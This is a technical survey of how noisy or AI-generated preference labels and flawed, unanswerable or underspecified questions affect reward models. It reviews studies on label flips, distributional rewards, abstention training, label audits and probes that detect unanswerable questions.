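Labels from a real AI annotator are a better guide to AI-labelled data than artificially flipped labels. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash relabel 155,577 pairs from Arena, where users compare answers from two chat models. Gemini's label matched the user's on 68.12% of the pairs.

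The remaining 32% can't all be Gemini's errors, because users vote partly on taste and some vote carelessly. Gemini was instructed to judge helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and, where it applied, creativity, and to name a winner every time. Its instructions didn't mention questions that can't be answered as written. The researchers had also removed all pairs that users called a tie, probably including many with two worthless answers.

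Driss and colleagues then used different mixtures of labels to train small reward models, built on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Training on 45,000 pairs with users' labels gave a lower loss on the test pairs than training on 110,000 other pairs with Gemini's labels. Training on both sets did better than Gemini's labels alone but no better than the users' labels alone.

Random disagreement could produce this result, even though it looks like strong evidence against Gemini's labels. Near an even split, randomly flipping a fraction e of the labels shrinks the signal in each one to 1 − 2e of its size, so the same precision takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels. If the users' labels were all correct and Gemini had flipped a random 32% of them, its 110,000 labels would give about as much precision as 14,000 clean ones, far fewer than 45,000. The test labels also didn't come from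 Gemini, so a reward model that had learned different but reasonable preferences from Gemini would have scored lower because of them.

The ranking changed when the researchers gave each training pair its own weight. They increased a pair's weight if that would lower the loss on a separate set of trusted pairs, and reduced it if the extra weight would raise the loss. With weights, training on Gemini's labels alone came much closer to training on users' labels, and training on both did best. Some of this gain may come from ignoring bad labels and some from favouring pairs that resemble the trusted set. Weights also improved the models trained only on users' labels.

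The comparison doesn't separate flawed questions from sound ones, but someone could sample the 155,577 prompts, mark those that nobody can answer as written, and check whether Gemini disagrees with users more often on these. Experts would need to judge the disagreements, because users can accept a false premise too.

### Do random flips tell us about flawed questions?

If fewer than 50% of labels are flipped at random, every type of pair still has mostly correct labels, but the labels on false-premise questions may not be mostly correct. Several of these studies tested unevenly spread errors, though none tested quite this case.

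Gao and colleagues compared random label flips with two other kinds of error, both more common when the two answers were close in quality. All three did about the same harm at the same overall error rate, so they concluded that only the rate matters. But in the two other kinds, no pair was more likely to get a wrong label than a correct one. With flawed questions, some pairs may be.

*Aligning to Illusions* tested whether the damage depends on which labels are wrong. One test reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, another reversed those on the 30% with the largest margins, and a third flipped a random 30%. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal. DeBERTa then ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on unaltered labels, compared with 23% after reversing the clear pairs and 20% after the random flips. So the same number of wrong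 labels can do about twice as much damage when they fall on close pairs as when they fall at random.

It is hard to see why the close pairs matter so much. The paper's explanation is that they supply most of the learning signal. But under the Bradley-Terry loss, a reversed label on a clear pair produces a larger gradient than one on a close pair, so the opposite result would have been less surprising. It's also unclear which of the two tests is more like flawed questions. A careful judge would see a clear difference between a false answer about tigers' eggs and a correction, but two invented needle lengths make a very close pair, where the label is arbitrary and reversing it does no harm on average.

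Afsharrad and colleagues tested what they call systematic noise by moving labels one step up or down the seven-step scale. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench average was 0.846, slightly above the result with clean labels. They take this as evidence that the method works even when annotators misjudge the strength of a preference. But they chose the direction of each move at random, so the errors largely averaged out, and a single step can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. An annotator who consistently favoured the more direct answer would be a much harder test.

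A study's stated flip rate may also differ from the real one. Zhu and Kang found an example in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the policy's answer against a stored one and no reward model is involved. Earlier researchers had trained on mathematics problems whose stored answers were supposedly all wrong, and accuracy came within 5% of training on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the "wrong" answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in other cases the program had failed to recognise the right answer in a different format.

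They then cleaned the dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed the valid answers to each problem, and a program and a GPT-5 judge removed every stored answer that matched one of them, which took out 16.4% of the data. They found no mistakes by the judge in a final manual check of 100 examples. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower on three sets of mathematics tests than one trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

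Existing corrections didn't help much. With half the stored answers wrong, the researchers tested five improved training algorithms and gave one of them the true error rate. None was consistently better than plain GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data.

The wrong answers in this dataset came from the same Qwen model that the researchers trained, and the policy reproduced them easily. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than on clean data. With AI-labelled preferences, an annotator and a policy may share a false belief in the same way, and a rising reward would then be a bad sign. The comparison is limited because a policy trained on stored answers is rewarded for matching a single result, while a preference label only ranks two.

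The "clean" data in preference experiments already contains errors. *Aligning to Illusions* estimates the existing noise in HH-RLHF at 10–15%, and when 50 people judged a selection of its test pairs, they agreed with the recorded labels only 56% of the time. Random flips also correct some of the labels that were already wrong. If 15% are wrong at the start and a researcher flips 30% at random, the total is 0.15 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.15 × 0.30 = 36%. An experiment that appears to compare 0% with 30% wrong labels is then comparing 15% with 36%.

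Large errors in AI-labelled data can go unnoticed. The same paper mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found by inspecting the data months after its release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

Zhu and Kang also tested naturally occurring errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions to turn into database queries, and found that 372 needed correcting. The errors stem partly from the ambiguity of everyday language, so they resemble the errors that underspecified questions cause more closely than random flips do. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points lower when trained on the original data than when trained on the corrected data. However, the original labels came from people, and the experiment measured policies, not reward models.

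None of these studies varies only the share of flawed questions in AI-labelled data and measures the reward model's accuracy. FalseQA would make such an experiment fairly easy, because each of its false-premise questions has a nearly identical version with a true premise. A researcher could start with 24,000 sound prompts, including the 1,187 true versions from FalseQA's training split, and gradually replace those 1,187 with their false counterparts. This would raise the share of flawed questions from zero to about 5%, while the same models answered and the same AI annotator labelled at every stage. Repeating the last stage with labels from careful human annotators would show whether the damage comes from the questions or from the AI annotator.

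The reward model would need a separate test on false-premise questions, because the damage might barely show in overall accuracy. Even if the annotator mislabelled 70% of these questions, that would add only 3.5 percentage points of wrong labels to the whole dataset. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by less than one point when 10% of labels were flipped at random.

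## What does a reward model learn to prefer when a question is flawed?

A reward model scores every answer it receives, even if the question makes no sense. For the tiger question, the correction should score well above an invented egg size. The two invented lengths for the needle in the monkey's ear should get nearly equal scores. So should "Atlanta" and "Tbilisi" if users split evenly over which Georgia they mean, although there each answer is right for half of them. Test accuracy shows little of this because it doesn't measure the size of the margin between scores.

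### Margins when people disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the margins of reward models with the amount of disagreement among annotators in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each labelled by four people, who picked an answer or called a tie and marked their preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each labelled by three to five people, who scored each answer from 1 to 5. A difference of two points or more counted as a significant preference.

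The researchers called a pair "diverging" if its annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. That was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's original release leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers added them back.

They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes. A pair can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

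| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
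| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers counted a task as underspecified if the two answers addressed different, valid readings of it. For example, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. In one reply the model introduced itself as a server, while in the other it showed a command prompt and waited for input. Multiplying the shares suggests that underspecified prompts contributed to disagreement in about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures are rough because the researchers read at most 150 pairs from each dataset.

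The taxonomy has no category for false premises, but some of its examples contain them. One user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply listed some, the other said there aren't any, and the researchers classed the disagreement under safety. Another user asked why Latinos are privileged. One reply corrected the assumption, but the researchers classed both replies as refusals. Flawed questions of all kinds therefore probably account for more of the disagreement than the first row suggests.

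Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects people's differing views rather than mistakes. If so, a method that treats the minority's labels as flipped will often "correct" labels that were right for the people who gave them.

The researchers then trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on each dataset, some on the majority's label and some on every annotator's label. They report that margins on diverging pairs were similar to those on pairs where people agreed, even after training on every label. For one model, which learned to predict HelpSteer2's scores, "similar" is a little strong. Its average margin was 1.57 on pairs where people agreed, 0.86 on pairs that most people called a tie, and 1.22 on diverging pairs, about halfway between the two. The model favoured one answer more strongly, with a margin of 1.34, on the more sharply divided pairs, where some annotators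 significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other.

### Giving the reward a spread

If reward models recognised disagreement, a small margin would be a sign of it. Zhang and colleagues tested this using AUROC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. With a small margin as the sign of disagreement, Bradley-Terry models trained on the majority's labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. If the other pairs included agreed ties, which also have small margins, that would explain part of this result.

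The researchers' alternative is a distributional reward model. Instead of a single number, it gives each answer a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which stands for how much people differ about the answer. The difference between the rewards of answers A and B then also follows a normal distribution:

mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ accounts for people judging similar answers alike, and during training it is higher for pairs that more annotators called a tie. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted shares of these three judgments match the annotators' shares.

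Suppose two answers have uncorrelated rewards with the same mean. If each reward has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 76% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference, which would fit the needle pair. If each has a standard deviation of 1.5, it predicts that only 19% will call a tie and 48% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two answers, which would fit the Georgia pair. An ordinary reward model can only give both pairs a margin of zero.

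The model with means and spreads reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref. On HelpSteer2, a variant that predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648. Both are about 0.16 higher than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same dataset, as the paper reports. The model with means and spreads picked the preferred answer as often as the Bradley-Terry models did, while the variant was about two points less accurate. But at an AUROC of 0.65, about a third of comparisons between a diverging pair and a non-diverging one still rank the two in the wrong order. That may be good enough for choosing which pairs a person should review, but not for deleting pairs automatically.

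A normal distribution has only one peak, so it poorly fits the people who ask about Georgia, who form two groups with opposite views of "Atlanta". In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) do not assume a shape for the reward distribution. Their model starts from random noise and turns it into a reward step by step, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and answer. Repeating this many times gives a sample of rewards whose distribution can have several peaks. The researchers report that the samples show more peaks as human disagreement grows, and that training with the model produced better policies.

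Ordinary preference pairs don't contain reward values for such a model to learn from, so Wang and colleagues assign the chosen and rejected answers made-up values one point apart. The needle pair would get the same gap as the tiger pair. The model could learn that the needle answers are equally good only if some similar pairs were labelled one way and some the other.

AI-labelled data limits what distributional reward models can learn, because they learn a spread of scores from disagreement between labels. An AI annotator usually gives one label per pair, and if it always takes "Georgia" to mean the US state, its labels won't contain that disagreement.

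### Errors on pairs that are hard to tell apart

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied the errors of a reward model on HH-RLHF, the human-labelled dialogue data on which it had trained. The model, from the OpenAssistant project, has 435 million parameters. In 26% of the pairs, it gave a higher score to the answer that people had rejected. (The paper's abstract seems to apply this figure only to pairs where a language model disagreed with the human label, but the main text gives it as a share of all pairs.)

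An earlier version of the model, which hadn't trained on HH-RLHF, ranked 43% of the pairs against the human label. Both versions got 18% of all pairs wrong, and the later version, which had trained on the dataset, also got 8% wrong that the earlier one had ranked correctly.

The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer as helpful or not and harmless or not. In 73% of the pairs, these labels gave no reason to prefer either answer. The researchers also read some pairs themselves and often couldn't tell the two answers apart. They found that the reward model was more likely to contradict the human label when the answers had similar features. They suggest that either people's choices between such answers are noisy or the model isn't accurate enough to distinguish them.

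Where GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model also agreed with the label, but on only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed with it. Some of the 26% may therefore be cases in which the human label was wrong and the reward model's ranking was right. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may share a bias, so their agreement doesn't settle which ranking was right.

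Flawed questions can produce answers that are hard to tell apart, but so can sound questions with two good answers. Revel and colleagues examined the features of the answers and didn't check whether the questions could be answered. Their results are consistent with flawed questions causing reward-model errors, but they don't show how many of the errors flawed questions cause.

### Scoring equally good answers equally

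The Ties section of the *RewardBench 2* benchmark tests whether a reward model treats equally good answers as equal. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wrote its 102 questions with some help from AI models. One question is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of incorrect ones.

The score combines two tests. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between the correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 4.0, "green" 3.8, "violet" 3.5 and "brown" 1.0. It passes both tests, because the correct answers are within 0.5 of each other and at least 2.5 above "brown". If it gives "green" 2.5 and "violet" 1.5 instead, it still passes the first test but fails the second. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those scores imply that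 "red" beats "violet" 92% of the time, although both are equally correct.

The table gives some of the scores in the paper, which are for models from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Type | Ties score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 88.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 86.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | AI judge | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | AI judge | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 74.1 |
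| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AI judge | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 60.6 |

Small reward models can do far worse. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports scores of 5.5 and 6.1 for ordinary reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Comparable scores for newer systems are harder to find, partly because Ties doesn't suit every evaluation. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves it out because its judges have to pick one best answer. *VERA* (2026), which adapts AI judges to new data, replaces the margins with a discrete choice and warns that its results aren't comparable with published ones.

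Training data sometimes made a large difference. Malik and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 62.4 on Ties after training on about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, 56.0 after training on a curated set of 80,000 pairs, and 87.6 after training on both. Four other models of similar size gained only 3 to 8 points from the combination. The size of the Qwen result may be partly luck, because each figure is the best of several training runs and Ties has only 102 questions.

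Ties comes close to testing the Georgia question, which also has more than one acceptable short answer. It is a weaker test of the needle question, because every question in Ties has correct answers. A reward model could get full marks on Ties and still strongly prefer one invented needle length over another.

### Confident answers, abstentions and corrections

Reward models can learn to prefer a reply that declines to answer. The safety part of RewardBench 2 pairs each request with one reply that rightly doesn't comply and three that comply. The best reward model picked the right reply 97% of the time, while guessing would score 25%. In *SEAL*, training on HH-RLHF increased the reward for refusing. But both results are about harmful requests, for which preference data contains many examples of good refusals.

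Training on general chat preferences can make a model less accurate at judging safety. *VERA* describes AI judges trained on such preferences without separate safety training. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, accuracy fell from 81% to 50% for an 8-billion-parameter judge and to 57% for a 14-billion-parameter one. These judges don't give each answer a score as an ordinary reward model does, but the drop suggests that ordinary preference data can teach a model to favour answers that comply.

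The AI judges in *Diverging Preferences* also favoured compliance. On requests about which people disagreed, they chose the reply that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%, and rated the rest as ties. When both replies refused, a reply that plainly stated its inability to help lost 71% of the time to one that didn't, while a reply that offered some solution won 74% of the time. These prompts came from a collection of harmful requests. If the same preferences hold for flawed questions, "I can't answer that" would score poorly, but a correction that goes on to give useful information might score well.

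Zhang and colleagues also looked at underspecified prompts. An AI judge scored replies that covered several readings 8.48 out of 10 on average, and replies that asked for clarification 6.94. That preference is sometimes right, since naming both capitals is the better reply to the Georgia question. But the judge scored single replies, so its scores, unlike double-turn labels, couldn't reflect how the conversation would have gone after a clarifying question.

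The same pattern appeared in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers to real users' requests. The researchers used their distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts and considered eight of them underspecified. In six of those eight, one of the models asked the user for clarification, and that reply lost five times. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but if such a judge labelled preference data, enough of these verdicts could reverse how a reward model trained on that data ranks replies to a whole type of question.

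Tone may also affect which answer a reward model prefers. When Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite some of the HH-RLHF answers without changing their meaning, agreement between the reward model and the human labels dropped by about three percentage points. If the rewriting made the chosen answer less positive, the odds that the reward model would stop preferring it rose by 13%. A correction often begins by telling users they are wrong, so it might score slightly lower for the same reason, although the researchers didn't test corrections.

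None of these comparisons isolates the effect of an answer's confidence on a reward model's scores. A direct test would match a correct abstention with a confident false answer to the same flawed question for length, format and tone, then vary only how certain each one sounds, much as EMBER did for AI judges on questions without flaws.

### What the policy learns, and a different reward

A policy can learn to guess even without a biased reward model. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) point out that many training methods reward a model for producing an answer even when the question has none. They cite Song and others, who found that models trained with reinforcement learning may invent a missing condition and then answer confidently. Song and others call this the "hallucination tax".

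Liang and colleagues trained a policy with a reward that makes abstaining worthwhile. Their questions are clear in meaning but have no reliable answer, because they omit a condition, contain a false premise or ask for something nobody knows. One asks for the value of x² + y but never defines y. A good response says "I don't know" and explains that y is undefined.

For an unanswerable question, the policy earns 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if its explanation matches a reference explanation. It earns nothing for giving an answer. For an answerable question, it earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and loses 1 for saying "I don't know". (It also earns a point for using the required format, whatever kind of question it faces.)

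To see how the numbers work together, suppose the policy answers 60% of answerable questions correctly and explains 80% of flaws correctly. If it puts the chance that a question is unanswerable at u, its expected rewards are:

answering: 0.6 × (1 − u)

abstaining: 0.86 × u − (1 − u)

Abstaining yields more reward than answering once u is above 65%. If the policy could never explain the flaw, the threshold would be 84%, so a policy that can identify what is missing can abstain more often without losing reward. Without the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the threshold would drop to 41%.

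The researchers started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They first trained it on 4,600 worked examples by DeepSeek-V3, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable. During reinforcement learning, a small verifier model compared the policy's explanations with the references. A stronger model, o4-mini, checked the explanations in the final tests. The table gives the results on Abstain-Test, a set of about 2,900 questions.

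| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: abstains | Unanswerable: abstains and explains correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Worked examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No reward for explanations | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
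| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

One version of the policy was trained only on answerable questions, so abstaining was never correct during training. It answered more than 95% of the unanswerable questions in testing. It was also the most accurate of the 3-billion-parameter models on answerable questions, so a developer who tested only on those would have picked it.

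On Abstain-Test, Abstain-R1 abstained on more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and explained more of the flaws correctly. Abstain-R1 had an advantage because the test comes largely from the same sources and procedure as the worked examples. The improvement was smaller on two benchmarks that weren't part of its training, where its abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 30% to 40% and from 82% to 91%.

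Compared with the original Qwen model, Abstain-R1 did preserve performance on answerable questions, as Liang and colleagues say of their method. But it was 10 percentage points less accurate than the version trained without unanswerable questions, and it said "I don't know" to a fifth of the questions it should have answered.

Rewarding explanations raised the share that were correct by only about five percentage points, because the worked examples had already taught the policy much of the skill. Prompting alone also helped a lot. With five examples in its prompt, the original Qwen model explained 44% of the flaws correctly, and a version with 32 billion parameters explained 60%.

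The method scores each response on its own with a fixed rule, so it avoids choosing between two answers to a flawed question. But the developer has to know in advance which training questions are unanswerable and have a reference explanation for each. The verifier can still make mistakes, but its task is much narrower than an annotator's, because it only has to decide whether two explanations describe the same flaw. The method doesn't cover the Georgia question, because the researchers excluded questions whose meaning is unclear.

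## How do people and models detect flawed questions?

Liang and colleagues could train Abstain-R1 to decline to answer because they knew which of its training questions had no answer. People who build preference datasets usually have tens of thousands of prompts and no list of the flawed ones. They can read the prompts and mark the bad ones, but that is slow. Automatic methods rely on indirect signs, such as conflicting labels, nearly equal rewards or patterns in a model's internal state. Questions without flaws can also produce many of these signs.

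### Annotators with notes and tools

The annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had far more help than most, because language models wrote five notes on each pair before the annotators saw it: the task type, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, what qualities a user would want in an answer, and how to judge that particular pair. When people checked the notes on 500 pairs, they agreed with 91% of the controversy ratings and 87% of the objectivity labels.

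The annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code. They could also consult other models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Compulsory searching should catch many false premises. For example, a search for the size of a tiger's egg would show that tigers don't lay eggs. For objective pairs, however, a language model judged in advance whether each answer was correct, so annotators didn't have to verify it. The model's factual errors could therefore go undetected.

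Early on, the researchers found many pairs in which neither answer was clearly better. In some, a user had asked a vague question and both answers asked for clarification in slightly different words. The researchers prioritized pairs marked as objective and uncontroversial, and each label applied to about three quarters of the data. They discarded any pair for which the annotator couldn't tell which answer was better.

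This rule probably affects some flawed questions more than others. The tiger question would stay near the front of the queue, because whether tigers lay eggs is a matter of fact. A vague request would tend to end up near the back or be discarded. Discarding it is reasonable if its two answers are equally good, but the prompt could still be useful with a different pair, such as a clarifying question and a careless guess.

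To test the protocol, the researchers had the same annotators label three sets of pairs with different amounts of help, then trained a reward model on each set. The starting model, trained only on a smaller seed dataset, averaged 71.0 points across the benchmarks. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this average by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with the notes and 3.2 points with the full protocol. Reward models trained on the three sets before this labelling already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that.

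Language models working without human guidance added only 0.1 points. They did 0.9 points better when their prompts included similar pairs that people had already labelled. More data didn't make up for poor labels. In an experiment on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on the seed model.

These results measure the effect of curation as a whole. The full protocol corrects labels, discards pairs and changes the mix of topics, and none of the five notes records whether the question can be answered. The results therefore don't show how much of the 3.2 points came from dealing with flawed questions. The researchers also observe that benchmark pairs tend to have a clear winner, which may favour a reward model trained mostly on clear pairs.

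### An audit of human labels

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, combined automatic screening with human review to study the human labels in HH-RLHF. Eight public reward models scored both answers in every pair, and the answer a model scored higher counted as its preference. All eight disagreed with the human label on 7% of the pairs, and five to seven disagreed on another 19%. All eight agreed with the label on 37%.

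Three people then reviewed 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of agreement. Unlike the original annotators, they could choose "both are good" or "both are bad", and they explained their choices. The researchers used these explanations to identify six sources of unreliable labels. The first column of figures covers pairs where all eight models and most reviewers disagreed with the original label.

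| Source of the problem | Models and reviewers reject the label | Both answers are bad | Reviewers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criteria | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both answers harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both answers false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

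Some of the mistakes are obvious. One user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original annotator preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. All eight reward models scored the reply suggesting a bed and toys higher.

Flawed questions have no row of their own, but some probably fall under the other rows. The subjective questions include some from users who asked for travel tips without mentioning their tastes, a mild case of missing information. Two answers that accept the same false premise would presumably count as "both false". When one answer asked a follow-up question and the other answered directly, the researchers treated the reviewers' disagreement as a difference in criteria. To find flawed questions, an audit would need to assess the questions separately from the answers.

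The researchers used their findings to design a cleaning method called Source-Aware Cleaning. It swaps the chosen and rejected answers if all eight reward models contradict the label. If five to seven contradict it, the method removes the pair, but only in the part of the dataset about harmful requests, where reviewers often found both answers bad. It leaves all other pairs unchanged, including those on which people may reasonably differ.

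GPT-4o compared answers to 100 prompts from two Llama-3-8B policies trained with DPO, one on the cleaned data and one on the original data. The policy trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time. That is a good result, but the figure includes any ties, so the share of outright wins may be lower, and with only 100 prompts it could be off by about eight points. The paper also reports that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%. But it appears to have tested each policy on its own version of the test labels, and the cleaned labels agree better with the reward models by design.

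The method should repair a wrong label on the tiger pair if all eight reward models score the correction higher. It can't do much about the needle pair. If the eight votes were independent coin tosses, at least half would support the recorded label 64% of the time, in which case the method would keep the pair. A bias shared by the reward models, such as one toward longer answers, could even make the vote unanimous.

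### Weak preferences and disagreement

An earlier form of voting used only the dataset itself. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. They defined a pair's preference strength as the average of the ten reward margins:

strength = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₀) / 10

A negative value means the reward models, on average, score the rejected answer higher. About a quarter of the training pairs had negative values, even though the models had trained on those labels.

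To check the measure, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. It agreed with the human labels on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54% of those near zero and only 16% of the 500 with the lowest. They also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data, ordered by strength. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Swapping the labels in the two lowest tenths made those pairs useful for training.

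Preference strength therefore separates wrong labels from arbitrary ones fairly well, at least in this dataset. But ten reward models trained on the same labels will all learn the consistent errors in them, so this measure misses those errors, as Cleanlab does. Public reward models trained on other data are less exposed to this problem. Yeh and colleagues found that their method worked better than cleaning with models trained on the same dataset.

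A strength near zero only shows that the reward models scored the two answers about the same. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a user wanted help starting an outdoor running routine. One reply asked what kind of running interested them, and the other asked what kind of program they wanted. The preference strength was 0.003. The request lacks some details, but both replies ask for them, so the low strength reflects two equally reasonable answers.

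The spread of the ten margins is less helpful for finding arbitrary labels than counting the models' votes. The ten models mostly agreed that the close pairs were close, so the spread for those pairs was small. It was only 0.22 for the running pair, compared with 0.75 for a pair about study advice that the researchers considered wrongly labelled. Across the dataset, the spread was largest for pairs with very high or very low strength. The votes on close pairs split roughly evenly, because tiny differences between the models decide which answer each one favours.

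Disagreement among people is also an imperfect sign of a flawed question. In the audit by Yeh and colleagues, subjective questions and differences in criteria or thresholds accounted for 94% of the cases where reviewers disagreed. Most of these were probably differences of taste on sound questions. Disagreement also doesn't reveal misconceptions that the annotators share.

### A hard question that looks flawed

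A question can also look flawed because it is difficult. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, compared GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback with scores for how similar each prompt's four answers were to a reference answer written by GPT-4o. A poor match between the two is meant to flag unreliable labels.

One flagged prompt asks who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard*. The correct answer is LaVern Baker.

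| Answer | GPT-4's score | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Cher, followed by an unrelated question and answer | 3.25 | 0.22 |
| LaVern Baker | 2.75 | 1.00 |
| Mr. Featherstone, followed by unrelated questions and answers | 3.00 | 0.08 |
| Adam Sandler (Confidence: 70%) | 2.50 | 0.11 |

This question is sound, but without the reference it looks a lot like the tiger question, because four models gave four different answers and GPT-4's scores were low and close together. Three of the models got it wrong, and GPT-4 ranked the correct answer third. The best remedy is to correct the labels and keep the prompt, since a rule that deletes every flagged prompt would throw away a useful example. None of the four original replies to the tiger question is a good answer, so someone would have to write one.

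Lee and colleagues also trained policies on the 1% of prompts with the worst match, using either GPT-4's labels or the similarity scores. With DPO, the similarity scores gave higher win rates on both tests. With SimPO, another training method, they gave a lower win rate on one test and a higher one on the other. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check a label, but the similarity score isn't always more reliable. If GPT-4o's reference answer relied on a false premise, a reply that corrected the premise would get a poor score.

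### Reading signals inside a model

It would be better to examine the question itself before anyone collects or labels answers. One simple method is to have a model answer the question and measure its confidence, assuming that confidence will be lower when the question is unanswerable. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using SelfAware, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions. The main measure of confidence was the average log probability the model gave to the words of its answer.

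Wagner compared this with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's hidden state as input. The hidden state is the numbers the model computes as it processes the question, before it writes an answer. The probe learned from questions already marked as answerable or unanswerable. The table gives average scores for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, on standardised scales where higher means more confident or more likely to be answerable.

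| Type of question | Answer confidence | Probe's answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, and the model was right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, but the model was wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence was higher for right answers, but about equally low for wrong answers and unanswerable questions. Low confidence could therefore mean either that the question was hard or that it had no answer. The probe grouped answerable questions together, whether the model had answered them correctly or not, and placed unanswerable ones far away. Across the five models, the probes detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for classifiers based on confidence.

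The benchmark accounts for much of the probe's near-perfect score. SelfAware's unanswerable questions come from different sources than its answerable ones and use different vocabulary, and a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a collection of real Reddit questions in which people had marked false presuppositions. On CREPE, the words alone gave an AUROC of 0.59, and confidence was close to useless, at 0.50 to 0.58. The probes reached 0.69 to 0.73, and a simpler version that compares average hidden states reached 0.74 to 0.78, which suggests that the internal signal is real but much weaker on questions that people actually ask.

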